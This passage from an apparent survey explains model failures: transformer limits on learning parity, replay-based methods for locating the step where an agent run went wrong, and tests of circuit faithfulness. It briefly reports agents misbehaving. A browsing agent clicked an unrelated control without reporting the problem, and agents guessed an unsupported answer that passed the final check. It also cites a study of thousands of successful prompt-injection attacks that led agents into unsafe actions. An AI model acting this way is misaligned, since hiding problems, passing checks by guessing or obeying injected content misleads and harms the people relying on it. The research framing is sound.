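If ε is zero, normalisation makes a tiny difference between activations as large as a big one. Given 16 activations consisting of 0.00015, −0.00015 and fourteen zeros, it turns the first into 2.83, and would do the same if both nonzero values were a thousand times smaller. This breaks Hahn's assumption that outputs change smoothly, so the transformer can reach any level of confidence on inputs of any length. In practice, ε is a small positive number. If it is 0.00001, the same activation becomes only about 0.05, and Hahn's limit applies again.

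### From what a transformer can compute to what it can learn

Chiang and Cholak tried many settings but could not train a transformer to learn parity. They found one reason by slightly changing the weight that computes the share of 1s in their own solution. The error rose and fell so rapidly that training could hardly have recovered the original weight.

Hahn's limit doesn't explain this difficulty very well. It applies equally to a task that Chiang and Cholak call FIRST, deciding whether the first bit is a 1, since changing that bit also changes the answer. Transformers learn FIRST easily, so the limit can't explain why they fail to learn parity but not FIRST. After learning FIRST, they may still fail on longer strings, a problem Chiang and Cholak fixed by multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the length.

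Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, distinguish parity from FIRST by average sensitivity, the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. On 100 bits, average sensitivity is 100 for parity, 1 for FIRST, and about 8 for majority, which asks whether most bits are 1s.

They then consider small random changes to the weights of a transformer that computes such a task, with outputs of +1 and −1. Sharpness is the average squared change in its output. They prove that for long inputs, however small the change to the weights, sharpness is at least about

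average sensitivity / *n*

The full statement subtracts a term that is negligible for wide networks. The ratio is 1 for parity and approaches 0 for the other two tasks. The sharpness would be 1 if the altered transformer always answered 0, halfway between the two possible answers. Slightly altering a transformer that computes parity on long strings therefore leaves it unable to do so, which gives training little guidance toward a solution.

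In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity but hardly at all for the other tasks. Parity on 25 bits was hard to learn, but some transformers did learn it, and their sharpness rose abruptly just as their error fell. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theorem concerns very long inputs and does not describe the training process.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty because each step then depends on only two inputs, the parity so far and the next bit. With written steps, sharpness stayed low in the experiments even at around 300 bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves an upper bound on the error that grows exponentially with length when the model answers in a single pass, but only linearly when it writes out the steps. The looser bound for a single pass does not prove that the actual error is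 larger.

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the method that worked for multiplication to a version of parity in which only *k* of the *n* bits count and the network has to discover which. If 16 of 30 bits count, there are about 145 million possible sets. An earlier theorem by Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki implies that when *k* grows in proportion to *n*, training on the answers alone can leave a model no better than chance after a reasonable number of examples and training steps. This can happen if the gradients used to adjust the weights are slightly inaccurate.

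Huang and colleagues write each bit as +1 or −1 and arrange the calculation as a tree that multiplies the bits in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. They start training with every intermediate result visible and hide one level of the tree at each stage. They prove that a transformer trained this way learns the task from a reasonable number of examples. In an experiment with 16 of 30 bits, a four-layer network reached 100 per cent accuracy after four stages.

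This proof supports a what-if answer about training, but only for a simplified transformer. Huang and colleagues set in advance which layer handles which level of the tree and which positions each result can draw on. As with Wei's grid, the design already contains the structure of the solution, though not the 16 bits. The proof doesn't cover the multiplication network, which was not given this structure, but it does make the explanation by Bai and colleagues more plausible.

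### Causal or mathematical?

Bai and colleagues add a term to the loss, and the network learns to multiply. It seems natural to say that the old training signal caused the failure. Buijsman would call this dependence mathematical rather than causal, and would determine its direction by the order in which the program runs. The experiments are the same under either description, so it matters little here which one we use.

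Hahn's limit offers a different kind of explanation. Buijsman, following the philosopher Marc Lange, recognises "explanations by constraint", which show that an outcome had to occur because the alternative was impossible. His example concerns fairness. Suppose a test should give two groups the same share of positive results and be equally accurate for both, among people who have a condition and among those who do not. Suppose also that it detects 80 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy people. If half of one group has the condition, the test flags 45 per cent of that group. If a fifth of the other has it, the test flags 24 per cent. Retraining cannot make those shares equal while the detection and false-alarm rates stay at those levels.

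Buijsman notes that the order of execution gives such an explanation no direction, because the theorem is not about any program's steps. He concludes that explanations of machine learning may get their direction from more than one source. Hahn's proof is an intermediate case, because it is a theorem about every transformer that meets its conditions, but it follows a changed symbol through the layers in the order the network computes them.

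The theorem also fits the form that Hitchcock and Woodward gave for explanations. Its factors are conditions an engineer can change, such as a fixed number of layers and a positive ε. But it can be used to answer only some what-if questions. The limit holds as long as the conditions do, however much the training data change. If a change breaks one of the conditions, the limit no longer applies, but success isn't guaranteed. For example, setting ε to zero made a confident solution possible but no easier to learn. By contrast, a successful change to the training shows one way to succeed without ruling out others.

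Before using the theorem to explain an actual failure, one also has to check that it rules anything out at the input length in question. If the attention scores can be as large as A = 5, e²ᴬ is about 22,000, so the limit on a single attention weight is above 1 and excludes nothing until the input has more than 22,000 symbols. The difficulty of finding the solution better explains why a transformer fails to learn parity on 25 bits.

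## Finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong

A language model works as an agent when it takes actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and reads each result before choosing the next. A run may have dozens of steps, and the final check often shows only that the task failed. The what-if question is then which earlier step would have had to be different for the task to succeed.

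Here is an invented example. A shop owes a customer a refund of 40 dollars. The agent reads an outdated policy at step 3, works out a refund of 30 dollars at step 5 and pays it at step 6. Correcting any one of these steps could have saved the run. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the Who&When benchmark in 2025, call an error decisive if replacing the wrong action with a correct one would have led to success. They ask for the earliest such step:

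decisive step = the smallest *t* for which *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *a*′ₜ leads to success

Each *a* is an action from the recorded run, *a*′ₜ is the corrected action, and the agent chooses every action after step *t*. In the example, step 3 is decisive.

The formula treats success as either certain or impossible. But agents usually choose their actions partly at random, so the same correction may work in one continuation of the run and fail in another. This randomness causes much of the difficulty in finding the decisive step.

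### Reading the transcript

The simplest procedure is to have a judge, either a person or a language model, read the transcript and name the step where the run went wrong. Annotators labelled the Who&When benchmark this way, without running corrected versions to see if they would succeed. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) cite accuracies of 25.5 and 8.8 per cent for early judges on the benchmark's two parts.

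Some of the errors come from how researchers present the task. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 6 to 24 per cent on the harder part by numbering the steps and reminding the model of the annotators' instructions. Judges may also lack information they need. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) objects that existing benchmarks show only what the agents wrote and omit the inputs and context that developers use when debugging.

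The labels are another problem. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In one case, a supervising agent told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem. It is unclear which agent made the decisive error. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53 per cent of the clear cases and 7 per cent of the uncertain ones.

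High scores can mislead too. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on the benchmarks they examined. In most of their own 596 failed customer-service runs, the agent had stopped or handed the task to a human while success was still possible, and by convention the failure in such a run is labelled near the end.

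They also used replay to look for the first database change that made the correct final state unreachable, and found one in only 66 of the 596 runs. On those runs, naming the last step did little better than guessing. This definition of the decisive step differs from the one in Who&When. In the refund example, the decisive step would be the payment at step 6, because reading the wrong policy doesn't change the database.

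*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, creates failed runs by replaying successful ones exactly up to some step and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept only the cases in which the outcome changed from success to failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known faulty step.

These labels are better founded, but inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) lists cues among the limitations of the *Who&When Pro* benchmark. On another benchmark, AFTraj, it found that a simple classifier reading one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall because the classifier did better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones. A judge's score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence of how well it would diagnose ordinary failures.

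### Replacing a step and continuing the run

A suspected step can be tested by returning to it, replacing the action and letting the run continue. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model propose *K* = 3 small corrections for each step of a failed run. A step's Causal Responsibility Score is:

CRS(*s*ᵢ) = 1 if at least one of the *K* corrected runs succeeds, and 0 otherwise

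They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7 per cent) on four sets of tasks, but they executed the corrected runs only on the programming tasks. For the maths, web-search and medical questions, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, so 354 of the 555 repairs are predictions.

On the programming tasks, CausalFlow repaired 41.2 per cent of failures, while Self-Refine, an existing method in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole answer, repaired 80.3 per cent. CausalFlow's edits were smaller, which makes them easier to learn from. Its counts for these tasks are inconsistent, because the 523 passes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 problems.

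The score tends to be too high because it takes the best of several attempts, and some will succeed by luck. The same problem arises when researchers patch one layer after another. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success regardless of the edit, a step would score 1 about half the time. Also as with patching, a successful repair does not show that the error arose at the repaired step.

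DoVer, the method of Ma and colleagues, tests fewer changes. It divides a long run into attempts, each starting with a new plan, and a language model proposes one fault for each attempt. DoVer then edits the plan or an instruction at that point and resumes the run. Success supports the diagnosis, and failure counts against it if the agents carried out the edit.

DoVer turned 18 per cent of failures into successes on one set of web tasks, 28 per cent on another, and 49 per cent on a set of maths problems. It confirmed or refuted between 30 and 60 per cent of the hypotheses about why runs failed. DoVer edits only the supervising agent's messages, so it can't test whether a browsing agent failed because, for example, it had no way to search within a page.

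### Redrawing a step many times

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, doesn't need to know the correct action. The method keeps the actions before step *k*, has the same model choose the action at step *k* again, and lets the run continue. Repeating this many times gives a failure rate, and for a run that failed, the effect of step *k* is:

effect of step *k* = 1 − P(failure | step *k* redrawn)

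Redrawing one step also redraws every later step, which complicates the comparison. Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides whether to grant a refund, and pays it. The decision is right 60 per cent of the time, and the other two steps make no difference. Redrawing the decision then rescues 60 per cent of failed runs, but so does redrawing the lookup, because the agent then decides again. Redrawing only the payment rescues none. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which here is the decision.

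This rule can disagree with the definition in Who&When, which picks the earliest step whose correction would help. Suppose, in the example of the outdated policy, redrawing step 6 leads the agent to check the policy again 10 per cent of the time. Shah's rule would then pick step 6, but only with enough reruns to detect the effect. Ten successes in 100 reruns would be enough, but two in 20 would not. Collecting more data could therefore make the rule pick a later step.

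*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses similar reruns to measure how promising a run still is at each step. This avoids having to name a single step.

Some failures need two mistakes. In one of Shah's tests, a run fails only if both of its first two steps go wrong, and a redrawn step goes wrong 30 per cent of the time. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of failure when the steps in *S* stay as recorded and the method redraws the others:

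| Steps kept as recorded | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.09 |
| first only | 0.30 |
| second only | 0.30 |
| both | 1.00 |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, takes every order in which the steps could be added and averages how much keeping a given step raises the probability. Keeping the first step raises it by 0.21 if that step is added before the second and by 0.70 if it is added after, so its share is 0.455. The second step's share is the same, and together they account for the whole increase of 0.91. Shah's program estimated the two shares at 0.44 and 0.45, and gave an irrelevant third step a share of about zero.

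These results show that the calculations work when the answer is known. Shah validated the method only on synthetic causal models like this one, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

### Why reruns need a baseline

In another invented example, an engineer edits one step of a failed run and lets the agent continue from there 20 times. Twelve of these runs (60 per cent) succeed. The engineer also resumes the run 20 times from the same step without the edit, and eight (40 per cent) succeed. The estimated gain from the edit is therefore 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points. Comparing the edited runs only with the recorded failure would have put the gain at 60 points.

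The uncertainty is large. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.155

so the approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −10 to +50 points. The engineer cannot rule out that the edit had no effect, or even did some harm. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of this size, the engineer would need about 95 runs with the edit and 95 without it.

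Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this comparison into their score. A model reads the transcript of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. They run *k* = 5 continuations with that action and five with the original action at the same step:

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

In a test of 13 recent models on 62 failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score, at 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

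The baseline success rate depended heavily on the step. When Canale and Soulis repeated the original action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7 per cent of the runs succeeded. At the steps Grok chose, about 4.5 per cent did. A single baseline for a whole run would therefore be too high for some edits and too low for others.

In one case, an agent refunded a customer for late deliveries but then sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43 of 44. The table gives the 13 models' diagnoses.

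| Proposed change | Models | Success with change | Success without | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: rewrite the email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: rewrite the email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: change a refund from 2.66 to 12.26 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

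Reruns from step 42 without a change succeeded fairly often, probably because the agent wrote a new email, whereas reruns from step 43 repeated the faulty one. But the five reruns from step 34 also led to a new email, and none succeeded. With so few runs, the difference could be chance.

Two of the changes at step 34 did as well as some of the rewritten emails, even though the email was what failed the final check. Canale and Soulis accept this because their score measures whether an action repairs the run, not whether it corrects the original cause. They also calculated how often each model chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the majority most often but ranked only eighth at repairing runs.

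Baselines matter even when the model always takes the most probable token, because results can still vary. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used that setting for web tasks in *Repair or Resample?*. They reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Of 536 failed runs, 6.9 per cent succeeded within three complete reruns. Asking the agents to reflect on their mistakes first lowered this to 4.3 per cent. Replaying the run to a suspicious step and giving a specific repair instruction there worked in 20.2 per cent of cases, compared with 3.7 per cent at a random step. This is good evidence that the combination helps, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of step and how much from the instruction.

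A rerun can also pass the final check without correcting the fault. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, agents were asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They never found the weather records, but in one rerun they guessed 30 per cent from general knowledge, and that answer passed.

### The demand for an executed counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading finished transcripts cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. Their example is 9,199 successful attacks, in which malicious content led agents to take unsafe actions. The content arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9 per cent of these attacks, but the benchmark used that route in 84.6 per cent of its labelled tasks, so the high share does not by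 itself show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. They found no clear difference between routes after adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour.

They want anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history to test the claim by running it. The researcher should return to a saved point in the run, change only the history that the agent sees, and compare the continuation with one that has the original history. They describe four kinds of change:

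- Healing the history means correcting the agent's earlier errors in the transcript. If the agent then does better, seeing those errors was part of the problem.
- A provenance swap keeps the text identical but attributes it to a different source. In one experiment they cite, models corrected a false claim much more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory instead of their own reasoning.
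- A placebo history has the same length as the original but harmless or idealised content. It tests whether the agent got worse simply because the transcript had become long.
- Injection adds an error, an outdated value or a summary that wasn't there before, as in *Who&When Pro*.

The four need different remedies. After a positive result from the first test, an engineer might edit errors out of the history, but this would help little if the problem were the history's length.

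Researchers should also report how often a run restored from a saved point matches the original when nobody has changed anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing method, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay, that reports the measurement its claims require.

### Identical copies that differ from the original

They show why this matters with an experiment without a language model. A fixed script carried out tasks in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, in either 5 or 20 per cent of calls. At 24 points, they saved the state of the environment and restored it five times. The saved data were identical, and in all 24 cases the five copies behaved identically to one another. But the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one.

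The saved data had left out the position in the random number stream. A computer's "random" numbers usually come from a fixed sequence that depends on a starting value, the seed. Suppose the sequence begins 0.62, 0.03, 0.88, 0.41, 0.01 and a tool fails whenever its number is below 0.05. If someone saves the original run after it has used two numbers, its next three calls get 0.88, 0.41 and 0.01, and the third fails. A restored copy with the same seed starts again at 0.62, so its second call fails instead. Every copy restarts the sequence in the same way, so comparing copies with one another can't reveal the error.

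When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, all 24 restored runs matched the original at both failure rates. Even before this correction, the final grade was the same in every case because the script retried each failed call, so checking only whether the task succeeded would have missed the problem. The experiment doesn't show how much such differences affect real agents, which may react to a failed call in other ways.

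An engineer comparing 20 edited runs with 20 unedited ones doesn't need to reproduce the same sequence of random numbers, as long as both sets start from the same state with the same probabilities. The comparison shows whether the edit helps from that state. How well that result applies to the recorded run depends on how closely the restored state matches the recorded one.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) looked for similar problems in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps that agents operate by writing code. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs by GPT-4o without calling the model again. In their strictest test, a rerun had to reproduce the printed output, the changes to the databases and the final verdict. With the declared settings, 42 of the 71 reruns passed. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this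 to 68.

Most of the difference was superficial. In 25 runs, the first mismatch was in text about when a login would expire. When only the databases and the verdict had to match, 66 runs passed with the declared settings and 70 with the resets. But a live agent reads the printed text and might act on it, so ignoring the text is safe only when the rest of the code is fixed.

Even a rerun that passes the strictest test, matching everything the checker looks at, can differ in other parts of the state that matter later. Liu and Lu took one run and reconstructed it under both settings. Both versions passed, but they stored different login credentials. They then added a short program that logged out and tried to use the first credential again. In one version the credential still worked and the program could change a playlist, while in the other the logout had cancelled it. This is a single constructed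 case, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

### Repairing the history or preventing the error

An agent's mistake can change both its transcript and the world it acts on. In the refund example, the transcript records a payment of 30 dollars, and the customer's account is 10 dollars short. Healing the history would change the recorded payment to 40 dollars but leave the account unchanged. Preventing the mistake would change both. The following success rates are invented.

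| Transcript | Account 10 dollars short | Account correct |
|---|---|---|
| shows the mistake | 30% | 60% |
| healed | 10% | 80% |

Healing only the transcript lowers the success rate from 30 to 10 per cent. An agent that can see its mistake may pay the missing 10 dollars, but an agent with a healed transcript has no reason to check. Preventing the mistake raises the rate from 30 to 80 per cent, so someone who ran only the first test might wrongly conclude that the mistake had done no harm.

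The first test measures the effect of what the agent sees, with the world left as it is after the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this pairs a correct history with a damaged world, which would not normally occur. Measuring the whole effect of the mistake requires restarting the run before the mistake or repairing both the transcript and the world.

The state an agent starts from can greatly affect whether it succeeds. The ChainSWE benchmark has coding agents fix several bugs in the same program one after another. Agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when each repair started from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5 per cent when they had to build on their own earlier work.

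Preventing an error in practice also requires noticing it in time. In a second experiment, Canale and Soulis showed models a run as it unfolded and let them replace one action, without saying whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair on the failing runs was 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it had the complete transcript and the information that the run had failed. It tended to replace an early action with one that made the agent read something, so the agent could still make the mistake later. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

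### When reading the transcript is the better choice

Replay takes much more compute than having a judge read the transcript once. The failed runs in ReplayRCA had 66 steps on average. Redrawing every step 20 times would take 1,320 continuations, and since each would have about 33 steps left on average, explaining one failure would require about 44,000 agent actions.

Some runs can't be restored. An agent may have paid a real customer or sent an email, and Shah excludes tools with such effects. Websites also change. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, a site refused a request it had originally answered. Researchers may not control the model either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four answers they could compare matched. A model on their own system reproduced all 34 answers.

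Most investigators also read transcripts to decide what to test. Models that read transcripts produce DoVer's hypotheses and the repairs in ReplayRCA. A sensible procedure is to have a judge suggest one or two steps, then replay those with a baseline.

For runs that can't be replayed, Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a judge whose accuracy researchers have measured on a representative set of replayed cases. Such a set may be hard to find. In Liu and Lu's study with the declared settings, all 41 runs with at most one login request passed the strictest test, but only one of the 30 runs with repeated requests did. A judge validated only on the runs that passed would have been tested on only one run with repeated requests.

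## Testing how far the explanation holds

A judge validated on runs that replay exactly may do worse on other runs, and rules about failures have the same problem. A rule that predicts a model's errors on one set of inputs may not hold for other inputs, larger changes, other models or other conditions of use. Finding its range means varying each of these in turn and comparing the rule's prediction with what the model does. For the adder that carries only from the units column, the tests might look like this:

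| What to vary | Examples | Signs of leaving the range |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | longer numbers, or three numbers instead of two | errors that the rule doesn't predict, or right answers where it predicts errors |
| Size and kind of intervention | changing a digit by 5 instead of 1, or setting an internal value to zero instead of copying one from another run | a larger change undoes the effect of a smaller one, or two kinds of replacement give opposite results |
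| Models | the same network trained from different starting weights, or a larger network | different sums fail, or the same sums fail with different wrong answers |
| Conditions of use | written steps, a calculator, another wording | the failure disappears, or a repair stops working |

A correct answer shows that the adder has left the range where the rule holds only if the rule predicted a wrong one. The rule predicts that the adder will get 147 + 235 right, so a correct answer there supports it. If the adder is given a calculator and gets 147 + 255 right, the rule has failed, because it predicted 302.

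A difference in accuracy could also be due to chance. Suppose the rule predicts 95 of 100 answers correctly on the original kind of sum and 80 of 100 on longer sums. The difference is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 4.6, so the longer sums are very probably outside the rule's range. If the second figure were 90, the difference would be 5 points with a standard error of 3.7, and we would need more tests to tell whether the longer sums were outside the range.

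### Other inputs

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. Their measure is faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit reproduces when everything outside it is disabled:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

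Here *m* is the average logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and "nothing" means that the whole model runs on values from an altered prompt. If *m* is 4 for the full model, −2 for "nothing" and 2.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4.8/6 = 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

The researchers made 32 variants of four tasks: the one with Mary and John, addition, continuing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to complete "Box D contains the". Its variants changed the length of the list, the position of the queried item, the punctuation or the labels on the boxes. For each variant, the researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5 per cent of the model's connections. They then used 200 prompts from another variant to compare this circuit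 with the one found for that variant.

A transfer counted as failed if the borrowed circuit fell short by more than a noise floor. This floor was estimated by resampling the test prompts and measuring how much a single circuit's score changed, typically by 5 to 6 percentage points.

| Task | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
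| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The pairs come from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all small open models. About three quarters of the pairs are from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task.

In Qwen, the researchers found a circuit for questions about the first item in a list of eight and tested it on questions about the others:

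| Place of the queried item | Faithfulness of the first-place circuit | Faithfulness of the circuit found for that place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

The first-place circuit's score declines slowly up to the seventh place and then drops sharply. Testing only neighbouring places would have missed the drop. Rai and colleagues describe the circuit as falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but in their full results 0.93 is the eighth-place circuit's score on its own questions. The first-place circuit started at 0.80.

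Some of the 86 one-way results probably reflect poor circuits. Qwen's circuit for lists of three items scored only 0.41 on those lists. It fell short on all six other list lengths, while the circuits for those lengths all scored above 0.41 on lists of three, so this one weak circuit produces six one-way pairs. The noise floor doesn't account for this, because it allows for the choice of test prompts but not of the prompts used to find the circuit. Two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant's prompts shared only 58 per cent of their combined connections. A better baseline would be to find a second circuit from new prompts of the same variant and see how well it transfers.

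The count of successful transfers may also be too high, because only a shortfall counts as failure. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight passed with a score of 1.98 on lists of two, even though producing almost twice the full model's effect is a poor match.

A circuit that scores well on every input tested may still not represent a single mechanism. In Llama, a circuit found on addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while one found on entity binding scored 0.60 there and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on a half-and-half mixture of the two sets of prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. All but 2 per cent of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. Someone who saw only its two high scores could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks. The effect did not always occur. With a cruder search method, the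 circuit for the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding.

### Circuits for failures

Rai and colleagues kept to tasks that each model does reasonably well, as such studies usually do. GPT-2 small got every addition problem wrong, so it does not appear in the addition results. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to explain failures, and it comes partly from the formula for faithfulness. If the full model favours the right answer only slightly more than the disabled model does, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes meaningless. On lists of two items in coloured boxes, Qwen was right only 57 per cent of the time and the noise floor was about 122 percentage points, so the researchers had to drop the comparison.

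Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found the same problem in single prompts. For one sentence, a circuit with 31 connections had a score 0.267 away from the ideal value of 1, while a larger circuit's score was around 80 away. Such extreme scores mostly occurred where the full model's effect was tiny. The gap between circuit and model, before it is divided by that effect, tended to be smaller for those sentences, so the circuits were not especially bad.

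A study of failures should therefore report the undivided gap, or count how often the circuit's answer matches the model's, including when the model is wrong. It should also find one circuit on inputs the model gets wrong and another on similar inputs it gets right, then test each on the other set. If both transfer, one mechanism may be producing the right and wrong answers, as in the adder that carries only from the units. If neither does, the failures may come from a different mechanism, in which case a circuit mapped on successes would not explain them. However, Rai and colleagues point out that a low score on a harder variant may reflect its difficulty rather than a change of mechanism.

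### Going further in the same direction

People who learn that a change would have altered a decision tend to assume that a bigger change would too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank. A system refuses her a loan and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

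Her plan assumes that the loan would still be approved if she saved more than $14,000, and that being two years older won't matter. She might also assume that the same advice holds for other people like her. Any of these assumptions can be false. Günther and colleagues show a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in which working more hours makes the decision favourable and working still more changes it back.

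To state the first two assumptions exactly, let *f* be the model's score, *t* the score needed for approval and *x*′ the altered case. The approval is monotonic in a feature if

*f*(*x*′ + λ*e*) ≥ *t* for every λ ≥ 0

where *e* is an increase of one unit in that feature. It is stable if *x*′ lies inside a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and every case in the box scores at least *t*. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual says nothing reliable about the model's behaviour if there is no such box around *x*′ and no similar region around the original case. Monotonicity at the single point *x*′ is not enough.

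They propose that whoever provides a counterfactual should also provide an "explanation card" with its limits. Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. In paraphrase, the card tells the applicant:

- The system refused the loan because you have no savings. Opening a savings account and putting 100 marks in it would change the decision.
- This remains true for any larger amount, as long as you do not open a checking account. Your housing and any other loans make no difference.
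- Other changes, such as a new job or more dependants, may alter the decision again.
- The system refuses similar applicants for the same reason and gives them the same advice if they are under 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 marks in savings.

The condition about the checking account is the most useful part, because someone who starts saving might well open one. An engineer can also use the card to predict other refusals.

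A trend across many cases does not reliably show what would happen to a prediction if one feature of a single case were changed. Günther and colleagues used SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value that gives each feature a share of the prediction, to examine a model that predicts heart disease. Among the 50 patients most similar to one patient, age had a larger share for older patients. But when the researchers raised that patient's age and kept everything else the same, the predicted risk fell, because the shares of other features changed too.

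### Other ways of disabling the rest

A circuit's score also depends on what replaces the parts outside it. Researchers may use values from another prompt (resampling), average values, or zeros. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this choice affects which of two circuits of the same size looks better. They scored faithfulness by how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. Then, on separate prompts and always using resampling, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model or, on one task, the correct answer. A misranking occurs when the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on this second measure.

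They first made alternative circuits by swapping some components of known ones. In the Greater-Than task, the model has to complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year. Faithfulness misranked 4.4 per cent of pairs with resampling, 6.2 per cent with averages and 53.4 per cent with zeros. On the task with Mary and John, however, zeros did better than averages, misranking 19.5 per cent of pairs compared with 24.7 per cent.

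Among circuits that four automated methods found on tasks in ordinary language models, faithfulness with resampling favoured the worse circuit in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. The gaps were small, however. The favoured circuit was worse by 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average, and one point is only three of the 300 answers from running 100 test prompts three times each. The Greater-Than result with zeros is much more serious, because the favoured circuit was worse by 25.5 points on average. But the second measure itself uses resampling, so strictly this result shows only that zeros and resampling rank the circuits differently.

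Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the unnatural surroundings in which the circuits operate. To test this, they restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new prompts. The reversals on new prompts are less likely to be luck, but the search tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily it reverses correct rankings.

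An explanation that depends on disabling parts of a model should be tested with at least two kinds of replacement for those parts. If the results disagree, the explanation holds only for the kind of replacement that supports it.

### Other models and conditions of use

Testing an explanation on other models is most informative when they differ from the original in only one respect. Retraining the same network from different starting weights shows whether the explanation holds beyond a single training run. Changing only the network's size, or only its training data, shows whether the explanation depends on that factor. Models from different companies differ in many ways at once, so if the explanation holds for one and fails for another, it is hard to tell why.

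Testing an explanation on more models shows how widely it applies. The one-digit lookahead rule, for instance, fits Gemma-2-9B poorly, and on the multiplication grid only the network with local processing handled longer numbers. The same pair of task variants can also behave differently in two models. In Llama, the circuits for the first and eighth places in a list each fail on the other's questions, but in Qwen the eighth-place circuit works on first-place questions.

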